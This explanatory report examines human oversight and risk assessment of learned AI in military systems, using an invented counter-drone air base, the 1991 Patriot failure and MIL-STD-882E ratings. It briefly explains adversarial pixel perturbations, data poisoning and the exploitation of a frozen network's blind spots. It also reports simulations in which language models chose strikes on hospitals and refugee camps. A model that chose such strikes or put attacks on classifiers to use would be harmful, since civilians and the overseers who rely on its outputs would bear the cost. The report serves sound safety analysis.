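# Human oversight of non-deterministic AI in critical defence systems and the problem of assessing its risk

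## What is being overseen, and how defence describes risk

Human oversight of military artificial intelligence (AI) means keeping people in charge of what a machine does. They approve its proposals, watch it and step in, or set the limits within which it acts. Armed forces rely on this oversight because much of their newer software makes mistakes that its builders cannot list in advance. How far they can rely on it depends on how often people catch those mistakes and how much harm the uncaught ones would do.

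### Learned and programmed software

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) describes AI as machines doing tasks that normally need human intelligence, especially when the machines learn from data how to do them. Learning from data makes oversight difficult because the system's behaviour comes mainly from training rather than from rules that programmers wrote.

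Many learned systems are neural networks, which are mathematical models with many adjustable values. Assaad and Williams (2026) describe the common ways of adjusting these values in *Technology and tactics*, a paper on AI in decisions to resort to force. In supervised learning, people label a set of examples, and training adjusts the model until it reproduces their labels. A formula called the loss function measures how far the model is from its goal, and a large loss prompts a large change. Unsupervised learning uses no labels and finds patterns such as clusters, which people may then have to interpret. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model through rewards and penalties. Language models learn from the order of words in very large bodies of text, and developers can then adapt them to a particular job with much less data.

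Suppose that software has to tell a drone from a bird. A programmer could write rules about speed, height and the size of the radar echo, and an engineer could later trace a wrong answer to the rule that produced it. A learned system is instead trained on thousands of labelled recordings, and no line of its code defines a drone. The UK Ministry of Defence says a key strength of AI is that it can handle settings with too many possible inputs for traditional software. The ministry also warns of AI's "unpredictable and opaque behaviour", and for components with major risk or above it wants teams to record why they chose AI over existing technology.

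Software is deterministic if it gives the same output every time for the same input and internal state. Programmed software is usually deterministic, and a learned system can be too. Once training has ended and its values stay fixed, a network may return the same label for the same image indefinitely. When Assaad and Williams contrast neural networks with "deterministic logic", they mean that networks produce answers by statistical prediction, which leaves open whether those answers will repeat. Run-to-run variation occurs when the same model gives different outputs for the same input, as when a language model answers one question in two ways. Unpredictability is the inability to say in advance which inputs a system will fail on, and a perfectly repeatable system can still be unpredictable.

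A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions developers design and test it for. Many standards call this the "operational design domain". The UK Ministry of Defence does not expect the system, or any other software, to be reliable outside this envelope. It also accepts that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour inside it.

### Where armed forces use learned systems

The Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that Palantir supplies to the US military, combines several of the main uses. For object recognition, Maven uses image-analysis software trained on millions of labelled pictures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The software draws yellow boxes round possible targets and blue outlines round friendly forces and no-strike zones. For target recommendation, another component proposes which weapons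 platform and munition to use against each target.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the number of users had doubled since January, from about 50,000. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that Maven had helped US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. That figure does not show how many of the targets were wrong, and the public evidence on this is thin and not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia, found no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm. It reported that harm had increased when the software came in, although the timing does not prove that the software caused the increase.

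Course-of-action planning software proposes ways to carry out a mission. Maven also does some of this; Daily Tribune's *War, accelerated* (2026) describes it mapping whole battlefields and suggesting responses from the forces available. An older British trial shows the work in more detail. In May 2021, on Exercise Spring Storm, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade used a machine-learning system, given data on terrain and surroundings, to support their planning. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) reports that the system took significantly less time than the human team and produced results at least as good, though this is the customer's assessment rather than an independent tester's.

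Most people picture military AI as uncrewed vehicles. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that on 1 October 2026 the US Army ordered faster fielding of autonomous systems, including combat vehicles, resupply boats and breaching systems, by fiscal year 2028.

Language models are now used in both military operations and office work. Operators can question Maven in ordinary English, and the Daily Tribune names Anthropic's Claude as one of the models that powered some of these functions before a dispute over usage limits disrupted the arrangement. The UK Ministry of Defence includes language models in human-resources applications among the uses its directive covers, and credits an "AI/Human partnership" with help on the directive's foreword. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*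 (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon was piloting AI to manage classification. Errors in generated text cause harm indirectly. The UK ministry worries that a believable wrong answer could lead an operator into a poor decision, and considers such an error subtler than a vehicle driving the wrong way.

### Three forms of oversight

In approval before action, which many writers call "human in the loop", the machine does not act until a person consents. The person examines the proposal, checks it against whatever else is known, and accepts or refuses it.

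Under supervision with veto, or "human on the loop", the system acts unless a person stops it, so the person has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and intervene, all before the effect occurs.

Under delegation within limits, people set the bounds before launch, and the system then acts inside them without further human judgement. The bounds may concern place, time or function, such as a given area, the next hour, or attacking only radar transmitters. The practice is older than modern AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Israeli Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radars by itself.

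American policy uses different categories. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) mainly distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, which roughly matches approval before action. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Operator-supervised weapons, which match supervision with veto, are autonomous weapons that the operator can override but does not have to approve or trigger. The wording may change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the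 directive within 90 days.

The form of oversight depends on how a force uses a weapon as much as on the weapon itself. Anduril, an American manufacturer, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can fly the whole mission by itself. But an operator still makes the final call on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. The same drone could operate under either arrangement, and a commander could switch between them.

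The boundaries are not sharp either. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones now search for single tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation, the operator's approval has become much closer to delegation, though no one decided that it should.

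Approval can also become cursory when there are too many recommendations to review. The head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has put Maven's capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and Tom's Hardware also mentions a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. If 20 people divided that number equally, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. Nobody has shown that a real cell works at that pace, but requiring prior consent does not by itself guarantee that each recommendation is properly examined.

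Official policy does not settle which form of human oversight to use. British ministers promise "meaningful human control" and the Pentagon "appropriate levels of human judgment". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the United States does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does.

### Severity, likelihood and controls

Defence organisations describe risk as a combination of severity, which is how bad the outcome of a failure would be, and likelihood, which is how often the failure is expected. A spelling mistake in every memo is trivial even though it is frequent, but no commander would call shooting down an airliner a small risk just because it is very rare. The American safety standard MIL-STD-882E provides a severity scale and a matrix for combining severity with likelihood.

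Inherent risk is the risk before any controls are in place, and residual risk is what remains with controls, including human oversight, in place. The UK Ministry of Defence uses residual risk to set the level of approval an AI project needs, and its definition assumes that controls are "in place and working as intended". Projects whose residual risk is rated critical go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, or exceptionally to ministers, while those rated moderate or minor stay with the organisation that runs them.

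When a project team lists the operator as a control, the residual risk rating is only as reliable as the evidence about the operator. If the team assumes that the operator will catch nearly every error, the rating falls, and the decision to field the system may pass to someone more junior. If that assumption is too generous, the real risk is higher than the rating indicates.

"Critical" has a second meaning besides the top grade on a risk scale. Engineers call a function safety-critical when its failure could kill or injure people, and such functions carry extra requirements. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, for example, require human review and approval of any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. In defence it makes sense to count failures to act as well,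 since an air-defence system that fails to respond to an attack can lead to as many deaths as one that fires at the wrong aircraft. Whether a system is critical therefore depends on its job and how far people rely on the software to do it. An image classifier that is not critical when it sorts archive footage becomes critical when it is connected to a gun.

### A counter-drone system at an air base

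The example here is an invented air base, and its figures are illustrative. Radar and cameras follow everything moving in the air nearby, and the record of each object is called a track. A neural network labels every track either "hostile drone" or "other". When the label is "hostile drone", the network recommends engagement to an operator, who accepts or refuses the recommendation before any action is taken.

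In an illustrative case, the network wrongly labels 1 in 200 civil tracks as hostile, which is 50 false alarms per 10,000 civil tracks. The commander will accept at most 1 wrongful engagement per 10,000 civil tracks. If the operator is the only other safeguard, the operator has to stop at least 49 of the 50 false alarms.

A good general record does not show that the operator can do so. Most tracks are easy, and an operator may judge thousands of them correctly but still misjudge the 50 that matter, which are the civil tracks the network classified as hostile. Those tracks may look hostile to the operator too, because the operator's screen shows data from the same radar and cameras.

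The figure of 1 in 200 warrants the same suspicion. It is an average over tracks from a particular season and mix of traffic, and the base may see different traffic next year. The commander's limit is also a rate per track, so converting it to a monthly rate requires a count of the tracks. It also treats all civil tracks alike, although an error involving a light aircraft with a family aboard would be far more severe than one involving a hobbyist's drone.

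The network can also make the opposite error and label a hostile drone "other", in which case the operator receives no recommendation and the drone may get through. Slow approval can have the same result. In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He has since issued a corrected copy, so details may differ (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Against a swarm, the base might well change to supervision with veto. The U.S. Department of Defense allows for this by exempting operator-supervised weapons from its special senior review when they defend installations against time-critical or saturation attacks and select only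 materiel targets. The operator who had to consent to each shot would now have to stop the wrong ones in time, and a catch rate measured under the first arrangement would not predict the catch rate under the second.

What, then, must anyone know about the network, the operator and the setting before they can say that the base meets the commander's target?

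## How learned systems fail differently from conventional software

Judging whether the air base meets its commander's limit requires knowing how the network's errors arise and whether anyone could have foreseen them. People who worry about this often call learned systems "non-deterministic", but they use the word for both run-to-run variation in the answers and unpredictability about which inputs will fail. Engineers can now remove much of the variation, but the unpredictability remains. It matters more for the air base, because the network there may well give the same track the same label every time.

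### Run-to-run variation

The most familiar cause of variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one at random, favouring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 69% and 31% at 0.5, and about 88% and 12% at 0.2. At zero, the software takes the most likely token, so the randomness should disappear.

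In practice some variation remains because of the way computers add. They store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an example with three digits of precision, in which 1,230 plus 23.4 is stored as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. This rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its steps. If a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The lab also took eight numbers that cancel out exactly, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

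Thinking Machines Lab found that when a language model answers a question, the order in which the chip adds numbers changes because of batching. A server groups requests from different users to save time, and the small programs that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, may divide up their sums differently for a small batch and a large one. The arithmetic behind an answer therefore depends on how busy the server is, even when a user sends the same question twice. Many engineers had assumed that the order changed because a graphics chip has many processors working in parallel, and whichever finishes first adds its share first. But when the lab ran one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, it got the same result to the last bit. The server is still deterministic in the strict sense, since an identical batch would produce identical answers, but users can't control or see the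 batch.

These rounding differences are tiny, and most have no effect. They matter when two candidate tokens are almost tied, because a small numerical change can then swap their order, and all the later text builds on the chosen token. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts continued to diverge from there. A test of one prompt on one model cannot give a general rate, but it shows that temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers.

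The lab then rewrote the kernels so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels are slower. On a smaller model, a job of 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the lab had not put much work into making them fast. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, a program for serving language models, and also identifies batch size as the largest source of variation. However, it adopts the lab's work more than it independently checks it.

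The fix holds only for one installation, because a different chip or software version can change the result. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured how outputs diverge across hardware, software and levels of numerical precision. They suggest storing a model's values in a compact 16-bit form but doing all calculations in 32 bits to reduce rounding error.

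A defence buyer can require repeatable outputs in a contract, but the system will run more slowly. Buyers of shared language-model services have the most reason to do this. An image classifier on board a vehicle may always give the same output for the same image if it runs on fixed hardware, uses no random sampling and processes one image at a time.

### Why a repeatable network is still unpredictable

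Suppose the air base has frozen its network, and the same radar and camera data always produce the same label. In the illustrative figures, the network still labels 1 in 200 civil tracks as hostile. Nobody can list those tracks in advance, even by reading the design documents more carefully.

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) describes the usual practice for conventional software projects in JSP 936, its AI directive. Engineers begin with what the whole system must achieve, work out what the software has to do for that, and then write low-level requirements for how the software will do it. They link requirements and code in both directions, so a tester can trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it and a piece of code to the reason for it. For a counter-drone system, a high-level requirement might be to tell hostile drones from other traffic, and a low-level one might be to flag any object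 that hovers for more than ten seconds.

With machine learning, according to paragraph 139 of the directive, engineers often lose this traceability in both directions at the low level. Training produces a very large set of numerical values, and engineers cannot pick out one that deals with hovering. The MOD instead requires the team to demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. This is weaker evidence, because "hostile" now means whatever the labelled examples have in common, and no collection of examples covers everything that flies.

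*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) compares training a network to fitting a curve through points on a graph. Its example uses 11 points from a simple parabola, some slightly off because of measurement error. Where the points are close together, the fitted curve follows the parabola well. In a wide gap, no data constrain the curve, and a flexible model such as a deep neural network could be far from the truth. The curve still has a value everywhere in the gap, and nothing on it shows that data were missing there. Developers have no theory that predicts how accurate a model will be. They measure accuracy on examples held back from training and assume that future inputs will resemble those examples.

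Small changes to an input can also flip the output. A classifier computes a score and gives one label above a threshold and another below it, so an input near the threshold can easily change labels. Images are more vulnerable because small changes to many pixels add up. In the simplest kind of classifier, the score is a sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with one weight w for each pixel value x. If someone shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and a shift of 1% of the brightness range, the score rises by 10, yet a person would hardly see the difference. Neural networks are more complicated, but they behave much like a sum for very small changes. Random noise rarely shifts so many pixels in the direction that raises the score, but someone can calculate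 a pattern that does.

The same score explains why wrong answers can come with high confidence. A classifier with two labels commonly turns its score s into a percentage with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 5 gives 99.3%. The score reflects how far the input lies from the dividing line between the labels, which has little to do with whether the training data contained anything similar. An object unlike any in the training data can therefore lie far from the line on the wrong side and receive a score of 99%. An operator who reads "99% hostile" as "right 99 times in 100" is assuming that the developers checked the accuracy for objects of that kind, which they may not have done. Stadelmann and colleagues mention several techniques for estimating uncertainty and spotting unfamiliar inputs during use, but do not think any of them removes the problem.

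People also cannot rely on their own sense of which cases an AI system will get wrong. MOD cautions that AI can pick up on different features of the data than a human would, which is why it wants special care with synthetic training data. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a language model that was asked how a surgeon "who is the boy's father", and who cannot operate on his son, is related to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the answer to a well-known riddle, whose many copies on the web outweighed the plain wording of the question. Hardly anyone who had read the question would make that mistake. At the air base, the network might classify a blurred quadcopter correctly and fail on a clear view of a paraglider, and a tester who picked difficult cases by intuition would have left the paraglider out.

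Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. MOD asks for training data from sensors with the same characteristics as those in service, and for checks during use that the system is still inside its operating envelope. Shift can come from ordinary changes, such as a new camera, a flying club opening nearby, or storks migrating through in March. Suppose, again for illustration, that such a change raises the air base's error rate from 1 in 200 civil tracks to 1 in 50. The software is the same and would still pass every test it passed at delivery, but there are now 200 false alarms in 10,000 tracks. To keep to the commander's limit of one wrongful engagement, the operator has to stop 199 of the 200. Before the change, stopping 49 of 50 was enough.

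An enemy will try to cause such changes deliberately. MOD requires teams to analyse the risk of misleading inputs and of data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data so that the system misbehaves later. Deception also makes the measured error rate unreliable, because that rate describes inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker who has found one type of drone that the network labels "other" will send only that type, and the miss rate in that attack may be close to 100%, whatever the tests showed. Defence has no settled way of testing for this yet. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez et al., 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, argues that methods developed and proven in civilian industry now have to be hardened for adversarial conditions. It plans an open benchmark for robustness between 2027 and 2029.

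An error also repeats wherever a copy of the software runs, whereas a hundred human sentries are unlikely to share the same blind spot. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines autonomous drones that kill civilians because a local clothing pattern, seen from one particular angle, triggers a false recognition. The reviewers had tested regional dress but never from that angle, and several platoons in the area report the same problem. The case is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. A second copy of the same network adds no protection against such errors, because two copies given the same input make the same mistakes. If the network errs on 1 track in 200, both copies are wrong together on 1 track in 200. Two separately built networks with that error rate would be wrong together on only 1 track in 40,000 if their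 errors were truly independent.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery guarding Dhahran Air Base did not engage it. The General Accounting Office, the US Congress's auditor, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992).

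Once the Patriot's radar has detected an object, the computer predicts where the object should appear next and searches only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the target's speed and on the time. The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and converted the count for its calculations using 24-bit registers. One tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, just as one third cannot be written exactly in decimals, so the converted time was always slightly short, and the shortfall grew by about 0.0034 seconds per hour of running. The range gate was off by 55 metres after 8 hours, 137 metres after 20 hours and 687 metres after 100 hours. From about 20 hours on, the target lay outside the gate, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

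The Patriot's error came from rounding, the same weakness of computer arithmetic that makes language models vary, but it followed a simple rule: it grew in proportion to running time and to the speed of the target. Israeli users had measured a shift of 20% after 8 hours, and the US Army's Patriot office received their data on 11 February. The system loses a Scud at a shift of 50%, which, by proportion, it would reach after 20 hours. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Programmers wrote a correction within days, and GAO examined the faulty machine instructions and checked the correction by doing the key calculations itself.

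The army had the knowledge to prevent the deaths but did not use it. Officials never worked out the 20-hour limit from the Israeli data, and they believed that nobody ran a battery for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The corrected software was released on 16 February but had to travel by air and road in wartime and reached Dhahran on the 26th.

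A sceptic could argue from the Patriot failure that conventional software can surprise its makers much as a learned system might. They had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft, from sites where it would stay for only a few hours. The army was using it outside that operating envelope, for days on end and against missiles two and a half times as fast. The fault affected more than one battery, so conventional software can also fail across a whole fleet. Modern programs are far larger than the Patriot's, and nobody can list all their faults in advance.

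Conventional software can also fail unpredictably, but failures in learned systems are harder to diagnose and repair. From the one fault in the Patriot's code, engineers could work out that any battery that had run for more than about 20 hours was in danger, and they could repair the clock without changing the rest of the program's logic. When a network misclassifies a paraglider as a drone, there is no faulty instruction to find. Engineers can add pictures of paragliders and retrain the network, but training adjusts values on which its other labels also depend. MOD therefore wants teams to retest old behaviour after every update, and it warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training erases something the system had already learned. Engineers also cannot tell how far the original error extended. It might have affected all paragliders, only those in evening light, or anything with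 a fabric wing, and they can find out only by testing more examples.

The difference is one of degree. The MOD says traceability is "often lost", some faults in conventional programs are never found, and for many recognition tasks nobody has managed to write workable rules. The difference still matters in practice. The Patriot's users could have been ordered to restart it every few hours, and that would have worked. Users of a faulty network are more likely to get a new version and a new estimate of its error rate.

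### Language models and military decisions

Language models show both variation and unpredictability, and two tests with military scenarios give some idea of how much. Both tests used commercial models that their makers have since replaced, so the numbers are out of date, but the methods still apply.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models, four from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, to advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China over Taiwan. The models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1 and scored the inconsistency of all 190 pairs, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. They repeated this 20 times for each model. To calibrate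 the score, they altered texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms scored 0.08 on average, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They chose 0.25 as a cautious threshold for a difference in substance between two answers.

All five models had inconsistency scores well above what rewording would explain. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more personnel for the time being. The second proposed spending $200 million on faster delivery of automated defences and authorising sailors to use non-lethal force against Chinese maritime militia. Scores fell when the researchers asked about a specific incident, a misfire that caused Chinese casualties, probably because there were fewer sensible ways to respond. They also fell at lower temperatures, but even at a temperature of 0.2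 the answers differed more than rewording would explain.

The researchers then set the temperature to zero and gave the four OpenAI models 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning. The advice still changed in substance. Rewording the prompt had a clearly smaller effect than random sampling at a temperature of 1, and for three of the four models the effect was about as large as that of sampling at 0.2. Some of the variation may have come from batching, which outsiders cannot control on a commercial service. But officers in a crisis will not all phrase a question the same way. In another of Kwik's invented cases, staff under pressure write urgent prompts, and an AI targeting adviser responds by favouring speed over accuracy.

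Differing recommendations can all be sound, because a crisis usually has several defensible responses. Human advisers disagree too, and Shrivastava and colleagues did not compare the models with people. Their test shows that the recommendations depended partly on chance and phrasing, but it does not establish how many of them were mistakes.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) counted how often models chose to strike civilian targets in a simulated air conflict. Each model went through 30 simulations, 10 in each of three regions. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, and every country chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of these actions were strikes on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and choosing one breaches the legal principle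 of distinction between civilian and military objects.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) |

The intervals are wide, and LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 are the only pair of models whose strike counts differ by a statistically significant amount. The region had no detectable effect. So the same model, starting from much the same situation, bombed civilians in some simulations but not in others.

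The rates look low per decision. Six countries taking up to three actions on each of 14 turns take at most 252 actions, and 3.47 of 252 is about 1.4%. But even a low error rate makes at least one error likely over a long enough series, as Stadelmann and colleagues show with inspection software that is right on 95% of images. If an item needs 30 images and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%.

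In Drinkall's simulations, the errors were not independent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation. If those strikes had been independent, only about 3% of simulations would have had none, but a third had none. Simulations with at least one civilian strike averaged roughly five, and the result is similar for all three models. The errors came in bursts, so a supervisor may see a long run of acceptable proposals and then several bad ones close together. The estimated harm per strike also rose during the simulations, from an average of 16.5 civilian casualties in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These estimates are based on three historical cases for each type of target, and Drinkall treats them only as a relative measure.

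No person reviewed the strikes in this experiment, and the list included refugee camps, which a real planning tool might leave out. Drinkall does not claim that military versions of the models would behave the same way.

### What repeatability is good for

Repeatability is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the air base engages a light aircraft. If the base recorded the sensor data, the version of the network and its settings, engineers can feed the same data in again and get the same wrong label. They can then change one input at a time, such as removing the camera image or raising the altitude, until the label changes, to find what the error depended on. If the network varied from run to run, the replay might produce the right label, and engineers could not tell whether the fault lay in the network or somewhere else.

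All this requires a recording. GAO found that the Patriot had no built-in recorder in 1991, and that American commanders did not use portable recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Israelis used recorders, and their data revealed the drift.

Repeatability helps very little with prediction. Replaying a recorded track shows how the network handles that track, but next month's tracks will be different. The base can estimate how often the network will fail on them only by testing it on many similar tracks, and the rarer the failure, the more tests it needs.

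A fixed answer can conceal a weakness. Shrivastava and colleagues cite earlier research in which disagreement between a language model's repeated answers helped to detect statements it had made up. An operator who sees the same answer every time loses that warning. Repeatability also helps an enemy, because a drone that a frozen network labels "other" today will get the same label tomorrow in the same conditions, at every base that runs the same version.

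## How military safety standards rate software risk, and what they assume

Before the air base could use its network, safety engineers would have to turn the chance of a wrong label into a risk rating, and an official would have to accept that rating. US defence programmes do this with MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). The standard has a separate procedure for software, in which having a human operator can improve the grade even if nobody has measured how many errors the operator catches.

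### From a hazard to a risk level

Engineers first identify hazards, which are conditions that could lead to accidental death, injury or damage. They call the accident itself a mishap. At the air base, the hazard is that the network labels a light aircraft hostile, and the mishap is that the base shoots the aircraft down.

The opposite error fits this scheme less well. If the network labels a hostile drone "other" and the drone kills someone, the enemy intended that death, but a mishap is by definition unintentional. An engineer could still argue for including missed drones, because the department calls a function safety-critical if its failure to operate would directly cause a serious mishap. A team that read the definitions narrowly would rate only wrongful engagements.

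Engineers then put the mishap in one of four severity categories. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, and losses of at least $1 million. Marginal covers injuries that cause at least one lost working day and losses of at least $100,000. Anything less severe is Negligible. The scale has no higher category for multiple deaths, so shooting down a light aircraft with only its pilot aboard gets the same grade as shooting down an airliner.

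The last step is to choose a probability level and read the risk from a matrix. The figures in the second column come from an optional appendix, and programmes can set their own if they record them.

| Probability level | Example figure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
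| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is only for hazards that no longer exist. The department does not accept training, warnings or doctrine as ways to reach it, so no operator, however good, can move a hazard to this level.

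If engineers could rate the air base's network like hardware, its risk without an operator would be High. In the illustrative figures, it wrongly labels 1 in 200 civil tracks as hostile, which makes the probability Occasional, and a wrongful engagement could kill. At the commander's limit of 1 wrongful engagement per 10,000 civil tracks, the probability would be Remote and the risk Serious. To reach Medium, the operator would have to let through fewer than 1 in 5,000 of the false alarms.

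These results depend on counting per track. The department also allows programmes to count per flight hour, per missile firing, per year of service or over the life of an item. If the base sees 10,000 civil tracks a year (another illustrative figure), meeting the commander's limit still means about one wrongful engagement a year. Counted per year, that rate is classed as Frequent and the risk as High. The same network and operator can therefore get two different ratings, depending on the unit used.

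### Why software gets a different procedure

A manufacturer can estimate how often a bolt will fail under a given load by testing a thousand identical ones. The same test would be pointless for software, because every copy of a program has the same faults and none wears out. The Department of Defense calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and says it cannot be estimated from historical data because most software is specific to its application.

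Engineers therefore replace probability with the software control category, a grade from 1 to 5 for how much control the software has over the hazard. They combine this grade with severity to get the software criticality index. The table below gives the index for each combination. An index of 1 is the most demanding.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
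|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no provision for anyone to detect an error and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that an operator or other controller must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
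| 4. Influential | Gives an operator information, but no action by the operator is needed to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigor, which is the minimum set of analysis and test tasks for that software. If the team does not complete those tasks, it must record a fixed level of risk.

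| Index | Required tasks | Risk if the tasks are not done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, and in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

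The programme manager can then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk at that level. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the new software rules, Smith (2012) explained that if the team completes the tasks, it uses the results to reassess the risk of the original hazard.

### The air base with and without an operator

If the base lets the network fire the weapon unattended, the software is in category 1. A wrongful engagement could kill someone, so the index is 1 and the team has to do every task on the list.

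Under supervision with veto, the software moves to category 2, provided the operator has time to notice an error and stop the engagement. A note to the standard's definition seems to require that the time available not exceed the time the operator needs, which is presumably the wrong way round. For the air base, the choice between categories 1 and 2 makes no difference, because both give an index of 1 when the mishap is Catastrophic.

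Approval before action is harder to categorise. The operator's consent completes the command, which matches the opening words of category 3 and would give an index of 2. But category 3 also requires redundant, independent safeguards for each hazard and more than one source of safety information. The operator at the air base sees data from the same radar and cameras that the network uses. Under a strict reading, the system stays in category 2 until the base adds an independent check, such as reading the aircraft's transponder or calling air traffic control.

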